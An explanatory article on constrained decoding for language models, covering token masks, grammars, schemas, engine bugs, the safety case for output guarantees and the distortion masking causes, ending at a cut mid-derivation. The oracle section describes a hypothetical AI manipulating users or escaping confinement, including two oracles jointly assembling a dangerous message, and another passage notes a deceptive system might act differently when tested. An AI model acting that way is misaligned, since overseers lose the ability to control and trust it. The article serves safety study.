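# Guaranteeing properties of language model outputs by constraining the output space

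## How a decoder restricts what a model can output

Constrained decoding forces a language model's output to follow a fixed rule. The model generates text one token at a time, and at each step a second program removes every token that could not lead to a permitted output. Outputs that break the rule therefore have probability zero, regardless of the prompt or the model's training. Software developers use the method mostly to get text that other programs can read, such as database queries and function calls. Some researchers also treat it as a safety tool, because a model that cannot output a certain command cannot issue it by mistake or under an attacker's influence. Critics reply that removing tokens distorts what the model produces, or that harmful content fits a permitted format as easily as harmless content.

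### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary, which in common models has more than 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The decoder, an ordinary program, then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generation ends when the decoder picks a special stop token.

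Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which greedy decoding continues "Once upon a time" with a young girl in a small village, while top-p sampling continues it with rivers that run backwards. Top-p sampling removes only unlikely tokens, so a forbidden token with a high probability can still be chosen.

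The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps. With $y_t$ for the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives probability 0.1 to "no" as the first token, 0.5 to "fee" after that and 0.8 to stopping there, the complete output "no fee" has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. A model's output space is the set of all token sequences it could produce.

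### The mask

A hard constraint fixes which complete outputs are permitted and gives all others probability zero. Because the decoder commits to one token at a time, it must apply the constraint before the output is complete. It therefore needs to know, for every partial output (a prefix), whether that prefix can still become a permitted output. For example, if only "approve" and "deny" are permitted, the prefix "app" can still become "approve", but "apx" and "approve it" cannot become either permitted output.

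At each step, the program that tracks the constraint, usually called an engine, computes a mask, which is the list of tokens allowed next. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule. The mask includes an ordinary token if the prefix plus that token is a permitted output or can be continued into one. It includes the stop token only if the prefix is already a permitted output.

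The decoder then sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity. Softmax turns those into zeros and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, a step called renormalization. Writing $A_t$ for the set of allowed tokens, the masked probability of a token $v$ is

$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{w \in A_t} p(w \mid y_{<t})} & \text{if } v \in A_t, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

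The sum in the denominator is the valid mass, the total probability that the unmasked model gives to the allowed tokens. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens and a rule that the answer must be "yes" or "no":

| Token | Model's probability | In the mask | After renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| no | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| perhaps | 0.60 | no | 0 |

The valid mass is 0.40, and dividing each valid token's probability by it gives the last column. "Yes" is still three times as likely as "no", but the mask has removed the token to which the model gave the highest probability. The decoder samples a token from the last column, the engine updates its record of the prefix, and the next step uses a new mask.

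Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that any output that reaches the stop token in this way belongs to the permitted set. They also show that masking at every step produces a distribution over whole outputs (the masked distribution) that generally differs from the model's own probabilities over the permitted outputs, rescaled once (the conditional distribution).

### Automata, grammars and schemas

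A permitted set can be infinite, so the engine needs a finite description of it.

The simplest kind is a finite automaton, which has a finite number of states connected by arrows that carry characters. The automaton accepts a string if the string's characters lead along the arrows from the start state to a final state. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives an example with two states that accepts strings made of an odd number of a's. It starts in the first state, each "a" moves it to the other state, and only the second state is final. Once the engine has deleted any dead ends, the mask allows exactly the characters on the arrows that leave the current state. Regular expressions, the search patterns built into most programming tools, describe exactly the same sets of strings as finite automata. For example, the pattern `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}` matches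 dates such as 2026-12-05, but also invalid ones such as 2026-99-99.

A finite automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot check that brackets match at any depth of nesting, but a context-free grammar can describe such nesting. The grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules, for instance two rules that replace the symbol S either with aSb or with nothing. Starting from S, these rules give aSb, then aaSbb, then aabb, and in general some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After "aab" the mask contains only "b", and after "aabb" only the stop token. An engine for such a grammar keeps a stack of the rules it has begun and not yet finished. In practice, a finite automaton can also handle this example if the text has a length limit. As Koo and colleagues note, 100 characters leave room for at most 50 a's, and a large enough automaton can count to 50. Different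 grammars can also describe the same set of strings. Alpay and Senturk prove that the masks are then identical at every prefix, although the engine's work may differ. In one pair of equivalent grammars, the work per token stays constant under one and grows with the square of the text's length under the other.

Most developers write neither automata nor grammars. They write a schema, a description of the fields, types and allowed values in a piece of structured data. The usual data format is JSON, which stores data as named fields. Here is a schema for a refund decision:

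```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "deny"]},
    "amount": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["decision", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A constraint on the decoder can permit `{"decision": "deny", "amount": 40}` but exclude records that lack an amount, have a third field, or give the decision as "escalate". JSON in general needs a context-free grammar because objects can contain other objects. But a particular schema normally limits the nesting, and Koo and colleagues built tools that translate such schemas into regular expressions.

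### Lining up tokens with grammar symbols

People write grammars in terms of characters, or of symbols such as names, brackets and numbers. Tokens come from the statistics of text and cut across those units. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma models, for instance, includes the single token `."),`, which closes a sentence, a string and a bracket and then adds a comma. Koo and colleagues show what goes wrong if an engine ignores this. In their example a model may call one of two functions, and each call can be split into tokens in two ways:

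| Text | Tokens | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | `fo` `o(1` `2` `3)` | 0.4 |
| bar(456) | `bar` `(` `456` `)` | 0.3 |
| foo(123) | `foo` `(` `123` `)` | 0.2 |
| bar(456) | `ba` `r(4` `5` `6)` | 0.1 |

With all four rows available, foo(123) has the best single score and 0.6 of the total. A naive engine that accepts only tokens lying inside one grammar symbol deletes the first and last rows, which puts bar(456) ahead by 0.3 to 0.2. The grammar permits both calls, so the engine has changed the answer without enforcing any rule. Koo and colleagues found this fault in the grammar mode of Outlines, a popular open-source engine, as it was in 2024.

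Their own remedy is a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads input. This one reads tokens and writes their characters. Chaining it to the automaton for the constraint produces a new automaton whose arrows carry whole tokens. For the pattern "foo, one or more times, then d", the token `food` becomes a single arrow from the start to the end, although it spans both parts of the pattern.

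Other engines reach the same result by testing tokens against the state of a parser, the component that follows the grammar through the text. Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so engines do much of the work in advance. According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), XGrammar stores which tokens are certain to pass, which are certain to fail and which depend on context, and tests only the last group during generation. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that this preparation took tens of minutes for common grammars under earlier algorithms, and presents a method that is about 18 times faster. Hua and colleagues handle rules that become known only partway through generation, such as those involving a variable name the model has just declared in a program.

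### Prompting, fine-tuning and checking afterwards

Developers had other ways to get well-formed output before they had masks, and still use them. They can state the rule in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Both methods make permitted outputs more likely but leave the rest possible. Developers can also let the model write freely, check the result with a program and discard failures. Like masking, this blocks invalid outputs, but it may take many attempts and may end with no output.

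Constraints help some models more than others. Koo and colleagues asked two small Gemma models to answer science questions in a set format. Without constraints, 9% of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses fitted the format, as did 65% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. With constraints, both reached 100%. If every attempt had an independent 9% chance of fitting the format, a check-and-retry loop would need an average of about eleven attempts per correctly formatted answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a new GPT-4o model scored 100% on following complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 scored less than 40%. However, OpenAI had both added constraints and trained the new model to understand schemas better, so the comparison does not show how much the constraints contributed.

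Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, compared prompting and masking more directly, on code that calls web services. Adding the relevant documentation to the prompt reduced the number of invented addresses and parameters, and masks derived from the services' specifications reduced it to zero. The study left out fine-tuning, partly because a fine-tuned model goes out of date when specifications change, whereas software can regenerate the masks.

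Real systems mix these methods, sometimes for a single field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation explains that its decoder cannot enforce a numerical minimum. If a developer's schema requires an integer of at least 100, the decoder guarantees only that the field holds an integer. Anthropic's programming library removes the minimum from the schema, writes it into the field's description for the model to read, and in some versions checks the answer against it.

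### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Masking changes probabilities, and two standard measures express by how much. The total variation distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

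$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose $P$ gives "approve" 0.75 and "deny" 0.25, and $Q$ gives each 0.5. The total variation distance is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.131. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the KL divergence to about 0.144. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if any outcome with positive probability under $P$ has zero probability under $Q$.

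At a single step with valid mass $Z$, the total variation distance between the masked and original probabilities is $1 - Z$, and the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the original ones is $-\ln Z$. In the yes-or-no example, where $Z$ was 0.4, these are 0.6 and about 0.92.

### Origins and current support

The technique is older than chatbots. In 2017 Chris Hokamp and Qun Liu published a search method that forces a translation system to include chosen words, such as a client's preferred terms. By 2019 researchers were using automata to stop speech systems from misreading written numbers. PICARD, a 2021 system for writing queries in the database language SQL, ran a parser alongside the model and rejected invalid continuations as the model produced them. According to *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026), Outlines and SynCode then extended the approach to arbitrary regular expressions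 and context-free grammars, and XGrammar and LLGuidance followed with faster engines.

By late 2026 the large providers offer constrained decoding as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide covers JSON schemas, including recursive ones. Its *Function calling* guide describes how developers can supply their own context-free grammar or regular expression for a tool's input, with examples that run on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic supports JSON schemas for answers and tool inputs on all its models, but rejects recursive schemas. Google's *Structured outputs* page describes support for a similar subset of JSON Schema in Gemini. For models that people run themselves, vLLM's *Structured Outputs* page documents support for schemas, regular expressions, fixed choices and grammars. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* page describes constraints that apply to only part of the text, starting after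 a trigger string and leaving the rest free.

The same documents list exceptions to the providers' guarantees. A safety refusal overrides the schema at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an output that hits the length limit may stop in the middle of a record. Anthropic also warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Google tells developers to validate the values because an answer can fit the schema and still be wrong.

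## The case for guarantees built into decoding

Researchers in programming languages and formal verification are used to tools that exclude a whole class of errors. A type checker, for instance, rejects every program that breaks the language's typing rules. Many of these researchers want language models to meet a similar standard. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who present *ChopChop*, a system for constraining generated programs, object that models write plausible code but "offer no guarantees of correctness". Koo and colleagues add that fine-tuning costs too much to repeat for every unusual format. On this view, a correct mask makes violations impossible whatever the prompt or the model's weights, while training and prompting can only make them rare.

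### How rare violations add up

Making violations impossible rather than rare matters more as a model takes more actions. If a model follows a rule with probability $c$ at each action, and its failures are independent, the probability of $n$ actions without a violation is $c^n$. At 99.9% compliance, the probability of 1,000 actions without a violation is about 37%.

| Compliance per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
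|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure, the failure rate per action can be at most about 1 in 100,000. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test trials without a failure.

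Real failures are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few runs, more runs have no violations, although the average is still one violation per 1,000 actions. Attackers increase the risk because they look for inputs on which the model fails and try repeatedly. An attack that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons not to rely on testing. Test results carry over only to inputs that resemble the test inputs, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave differently in it. The paper also points out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand.

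Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank safety methods by the situations they cover. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system, covers the inputs they tried. Alignment training covers at best the range of inputs that its developers assumed. A universal guarantee covers every action the model could output. Moon and Varshney compare this guarantee to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails. Depending on the model's own restraint is also risky in practice because it may not survive a switch to another model, as *NOMOS* (2026) mentions in connection with agents.

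### Why a finished output must be permitted

The guarantee follows from a short induction on the length of the output. A prefix is completable if it is a permitted output or can be extended into one.

1. Before the first token the prefix is empty. It is completable as long as the constraint permits at least one output.
2. Whenever the current prefix is completable, the mask contains at least one token. If the prefix is already a permitted output, the mask contains the stop token. Otherwise it contains the next token of some permitted continuation.
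3. The decoder can draw only tokens in the mask, since all others have probability zero. If it draws an ordinary token, the longer prefix is completable too, because the mask contains only tokens for which this holds.
4. If the decoder draws the stop token, the prefix was already a permitted output, because the mask contains the stop token in no other case.

Every prefix can be extended to a permitted output, and every finished output is permitted. The model's probabilities affect only which of the allowed tokens comes next. An attacker who controls the prompt, or even retrains the model, can change which permitted output appears but cannot produce a forbidden one.

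Computing the mask can take some reasoning. Nagy and colleagues give the example of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2". The engine must exclude "+" as the next character, because that would make 2, an even number, one of the terms. But it can allow another "2", because "1+22" can still become "1+221", a sum of two odd numbers with an even total. An engine that rejected "1+2" because 2 is even would be too strict, and one that checked only the grammar of sums would wrongly allow the "+".

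The same induction works for any constraint whose mask a program can compute. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) applies the idea to programming-language rules that context-free grammars cannot express. The paper also acknowledges that masking can distort the model's probabilities. The induction does not prevent this distortion.

A constrained decoder is sound if it produces only permitted outputs, and complete if it can produce all of them. A mask that leaves out a valid token makes the decoder incomplete, while one that includes a token it should exclude can lead to a prefix that no continuation can make valid. Nagy and colleagues show that even then the decoder stays sound if it checks the complete text against the constraint before releasing it, though the faulty mask may slow decoding or leave the user with no output.

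### What the guarantee depends on

The induction assumes several things, the first being that the constraint matches what its author meant. If a date pattern also permits 2026-99-99, even a perfect engine will allow that date. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such mistakes to matter more as systems become more capable. A measurable substitute for "harm" may track real harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so when a system optimizes against it.

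Generation also has to finish before it reaches the length limit, and the induction does not ensure that the decoder ever draws the stop token. Under the grammar that permits some number of a's followed by equally many b's, a model could write a's until it reaches the limit. Each prefix could be extended to a permitted output, but the truncated text would not be one. Developers can discard unfinished outputs or write the limit into the constraint, so that the mask stops allowing "a" while there is still room for the b's.

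Finally, everything the system can do to the outside world must pass through the checked interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If a model fills in refund records under a schema but can also send free-form e-mail, the schema does not restrict the e-mail. Bugs in the operating system or the hardware can also violate the condition, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. The condition can even fail within a single text. Some engines constrain only the part after a trigger string, and the mask does not protect a program that also obeys commands in the unconstrained part.

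### Bugs in published engines

The engine must also be correct, and engines are complicated programs that have to match tokens to grammar symbols within milliseconds. Park and colleagues tested several engines on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. For each grammar, they wrote five programs by hand, made the decoder reproduce them token by token, and computed the mask at every step. Since the programs were valid, every mask should have allowed the program's next token.

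SynCode masked a valid token on the Go grammar with all three token vocabularies tested. Park and colleagues suspect this happened because SynCode looks ahead by only a fixed number of grammar symbols. XGrammar failed to compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or went into an infinite loop on the Python and Go grammars. LLGuidance, released after the study was complete, rejected the grammars with the error "Parser Too Complex".

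Park and colleagues call these soundness bugs, but none of the reported failures let a forbidden output through. An engine that masks a valid token is incomplete, and one that crashes produces no output. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for engines that enforce JSON schemas, calls an engine over-constrained if it rejects records that the schema allows and under-constrained if it accepts records that the schema forbids. Only an under-constrained engine breaks the safety guarantee. Park and colleagues' test was unlikely to expose one, because it used only valid programs. The test suite used in *JSONSchemaBench* pairs each schema with both valid and invalid records, so it can reveal both kinds of error.

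An engine that is too strict can still make the results much worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) compared complete engines with versions that lacked support for some feature of the language. Leaving out support for some features, such as comments, did no harm, but other omissions reduced functional correctness by up to 97%. A developer who sees such results may well switch the constraint off and lose the guarantee.

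Supporters of the approach address bugs with proofs and simpler code. Koo and colleagues prove their construction correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, speed up an existing engine by grouping tokens that the grammar treats alike, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens to about 3,100 groups for C++. They prove that the grouping leaves the engine's output unchanged. But a proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. Park and colleagues wrote their own engine in about 900 lines of Python to make it easier to test, and still say they cannot guarantee that it has no bugs. Checking the finished text with an independent parser gives some protection, since a forbidden output then gets through only if both programs make a mistake on the same text.

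### Oracles with a short list of answers

AI safety researchers had an older argument for narrow outputs. They worried that an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions, might manipulate its users through its answers if it were much more intelligent than they are. For example, it might persuade them to give it more control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models a worst case in which the oracle gets its highest reward for escaping from confinement. In this model, at least one possible output would let the oracle escape, and the oracle is intelligent enough to find that output and will choose it if it is available.

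One of their remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no", and either word is very unlikely to set the oracle free. For a longer list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. As with a mask, the limit holds regardless of the oracle's intelligence and motives, so a hostile oracle can do no more harm than the worst answer on the list allows. A developer could now enforce such a list on a language model with a schema whose single field accepts only a fixed set of values.

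The proposal also requires that the oracle have no other way to influence the world and that it care only about the reward for its current answer. Without the second condition, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the danger with two oracles. Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message, one of 32 possibilities, is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they cannot verify the first half before they receive the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both would collect the reward for escaping. Masks have the same weakness, because constraining each output does not by itself restrict the combined effect of a sequence of outputs.

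A short list also makes the oracle much less useful. The designers have to know the candidate answers in advance and need a way to score the choice afterwards. To find out which company's shares will do best next week, they could list the companies and reward the oracle according to the rank $r$ of its choice among the $m$ companies on the list:

$$R = \frac{m - r}{m - 1}.$$

The reward is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. Even with this question, investors who hear the prediction may buy the shares and make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which giving the answer does not change which answer is best. If the question is which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, and basing the reward on how much better the oracle's choice does than the random one.

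In each case the user gets a choice without an explanation. A five-bit answer carries far less information than ordinary model output, since 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 3,300 bits. People mostly use language models to write text and code that nobody could have listed beforehand, so for most purposes this level of safety would remove nearly all of the benefit. This approach suits decisions with a few known options, such as approving or denying a refund.

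### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues extend the demand for guarantees to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They want each system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The verifier proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In their example of a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA, the specification excludes sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

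Constrained decoding has two of these parts, since the grammar or schema is the specification and the engine acts as the verifier during generation, but it has no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, verification can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, whereas people usually care about outcomes. A schema can ensure that a refund decision contains a whole number, but whether paying that amount hurts anyone depends on facts outside the text. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention Armstrong and O'Rourke's work on oracles as an example of "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety even if they exclude much that is safe.

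Rare failures compound again when a guarantee depends on a world model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A system that provably meets its specification relative to that model then meets it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is again 37%. A proof can remove the AI model's unreliability from the calculation, but not any unreliability in the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in their approach the assumptions are at least written down, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

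The British research agency ARIA funds a programme called Safeguarded AI that pursues these ideas. In 2024, the programme planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme redirected money from specialized models to verification tools because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple still prefers proofs to tests, arguing that a proof checker will be much harder for an AI system to cheat, because a proof must hold in all cases and not only in the test cases.

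In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by helping AI agents produce software and other designs that come with proofs. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully.

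Moon and Varshney, also in 2026, propose a version of the idea that is closer to constrained decoding and uses no model of the wider world. They represent the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted type, and prove that the software around it obeys a policy whichever action it returns. The user has to trust the policy, the verification tools and the link between the modelled actions and their real effects, but not the AI's training or its prompt. Their claim covers only properties of actions and system state, not truthfulness or deception.

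## The case that masking distorts the model

A correct mask keeps every finished output within the rule, but it can change how often each permitted output appears. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. That fell to 30% when they applied a mask for a grammar that permits 00000 and every five-bit string beginning with 1.

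The engine worked correctly. The model gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability as the first token, and the mask allowed both. But once the decoder had sampled a 0, the mask permitted only the output 00000, which does not fit the prompt and which the unmasked model would almost never have written.

### The conditional distribution

To call this a distortion, critics need a standard of comparison, and they use the conditional distribution. Let $L$ be the set of permitted outputs and $G$ the total probability that the unmasked model gives to them. Then

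$$G = \sum_{y \in L} p(y), \qquad p^*(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/G & \text{if } y \in L, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every permitted output by the same factor, $1/G$, so if one permitted output was three times as likely as another, it still is afterwards. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines faithfulness to the model's intent as preserving these ratios. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that conditioning is the only method that preserves them all.

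Developers can sample exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on obeying the rule by letting the model write freely and keeping the first output that obeys it. This takes $1/G$ attempts on average, where $G$ is the probability that a freely written output obeys the rule, which is far too many if the model rarely complies by itself. Masking produces a permitted output in one attempt, but from a different distribution.

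### Future validity

The difference depends on one quantity at each step, the future validity of the prefix, written $\Phi$. This is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from that prefix, ends in a permitted output. For the empty prefix, $\Phi$ equals $G$. The term comes from *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality, and Alpay and Senturk call it survival probability.

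Suppose the decoder has written the prefix $y_{<t}$. The probability that the unmasked model writes token $v$ next and then goes on to a permitted output is $p(v \mid y_{<t})\,\Phi(y_{<t}v)$. The probability that it reaches a permitted output by any route is $\Phi(y_{<t})$. By Bayes' rule, the conditional probability of $v$ is the first divided by the second:

$$p^*(v \mid y_{<t}) = p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\Phi(y_{<t}v)}{\Phi(y_{<t})}.$$

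Drawing each token from this formula would sample exactly from the conditional distribution. A mask records only whether a token is allowed, so masking treats every nonzero probability of future validity as 1. A token that nearly always leads to a permitted output gets the same factor as one that does so once in a billion continuations.

Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that no word may have more than five characters. A model might write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, since "mortg" has five letters. The sentence can still continue if the word ends there, but the model gives almost all its probability to finishing the word "mortgage", so a valid continuation is now very unlikely. Sampling from the conditional distribution would rarely have produced this prefix.

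### A three-bit example

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A model writes three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The permitted outputs are 001, 010 and 100. Each has an original probability of 1/8, so $G$ is 3/8 and each should have a conditional probability of 1/3.

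The masked decoder gives different probabilities. Either first bit can lead to a permitted output, so 0 and 1 each keep their probability of 1/2. After a 0, the second bit can also be 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each, and the mask then determines the third bit. The outputs 001 and 010 therefore have probability 1/4 each. After a 1, the mask allows only zeros, so 100 has probability 1/2.

Future validity accounts for the difference. After a first 0, the unmasked model has four equally likely endings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and two of them satisfy the rule, so future validity is 1/2. After a first 1, only the ending 00 satisfies it, so future validity is 1/4. The conditional probabilities of the first bit are therefore

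$$p^*(0) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac38} = \frac23, \qquad p^*(1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac38} = \frac13.$$

After a first 0, future validity is 1/2 whether the second bit is 0 or 1, so the 2/3 probability of a first 0 splits evenly between 001 and 010, giving each 1/3. The remaining 1/3 goes to 100.

Longer outputs can widen the gap. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a uniform model to the five-bit grammar that Park and colleagues used. The grammar permits 17 strings, so 00000 should have probability 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

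Dang and colleagues built an engine that also removes tokens from which no permitted output would fit within the length limit. This prevents truncated outputs but does not remove the distortion because, as they acknowledge, the mask still depends only on whether a valid completion exists, not on how likely it is.

### When masking is exact

Before rescaling, an allowed token's conditional probability differs from its masked probability only by the factor $\Phi$, the token's future validity. Rescaling cancels this factor if it is the same for all allowed tokens, so the masked and conditional distributions agree at a step exactly when those tokens have equal future validity. Alpay and Senturk prove this, as do Nie and colleagues.

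Masking is exact at a step whenever all allowed tokens have the same future validity (chance of reaching a permitted output), even if that chance is only 1%. Alpay and Senturk show that the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the conditional ones at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest future validity to the smallest. For the first bit of the three-bit example, that ratio is 2, so the limit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, while the actual divergence is 0.059. The second and third bits add no divergence, because either the allowed tokens have equal future validity or only one token is allowed.

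Masking is always exact at steps with only one allowed token, such as those in the fixed field names of a JSON record. Distortion is more likely in nested structures. If a model must balance its brackets within a length limit, for example, opening another bracket may sharply reduce its chance of closing them all in time. Nie and colleagues conclude that masking is safe for permissive constraints but biased for recursive grammars. Measured gaps range from negligible to almost total.

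Nie and colleagues also show that speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation, preserves any distortion that masking causes. In this method, a small model proposes several tokens, and a large model accepts or rejects them so that the results follow the large model's distribution exactly. Engineers therefore call the method lossless, but if the server masks the large model's probabilities, it reproduces the masked distribution. In tests of 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples stayed within a total variation distance of 0.007 from the masked distribution.

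Constraints that score partial outputs, instead of allowing or forbidding them, have the same problem. According to *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), applying most practical scoring functions step by step gives a different distribution from applying them to whole outputs.

### Which outputs gain probability

Masking divides the probability of each chosen token by the valid mass $Z_t$ at that step. Multiplying over all the steps gives the masked probability of a whole permitted output:

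$$q(y) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z_t}.$$

Conditioning divides every permitted output's probability by the same number, $G$, while masking divides each by its own product of valid masses. In the three-bit example:

| Output | Original probability | Valid mass at each step | Product | Masked probability | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
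| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An output appears too often if its product is below $G$ and too rarely if its product is above $G$. Lipkin and colleagues show that the average product over the masked distribution is $G$. In the example, half of the outputs have a product of 1/2 and half have a product of 1/4, so the average is 3/8.

Masking adds the most probability to the outputs whose paths had the most probability removed. When the mask removes a token, renormalization redistributes its probability among the other tokens at that step, so none of it reaches outputs that branched off earlier. The forbidden strings 101, 110 and 111 have a total probability of 3/8, all of which goes to 100. The forbidden strings 000 and 011 have a total of only 2/8, which is shared by 001 and 010.

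*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) derives the same formula but describes the bias as a pull towards prefixes that are easy to keep valid. Relative to the conditional distribution, the formula implies the opposite, because the outputs with the smallest products gain the most.

The decoder already computes the total probability of the valid tokens at each step, so Lipkin and colleagues suggest using the product of these totals as a warning sign for individual outputs. Several correction algorithms build on this product because it is usually infeasible to compute exactly how likely a partial output is to end up valid.

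### Two meanings of distortion

Papers use "distortion" for two different distances. Reddy and colleagues measure the masked distribution's distance from the unconstrained model. At one step this KL divergence is $\ln(1/Z_t)$, and they call the total over all steps, averaged over masked outputs, the "projection tax". Park and colleagues are concerned with the masked distribution's distance from the conditional distribution.

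The two are closely related. For any permitted output, $p^*(y) = p(y)/G$, and therefore

$$\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \ln\frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)} + \ln\frac{1}{G}.$$

Averaging over the masked distribution gives

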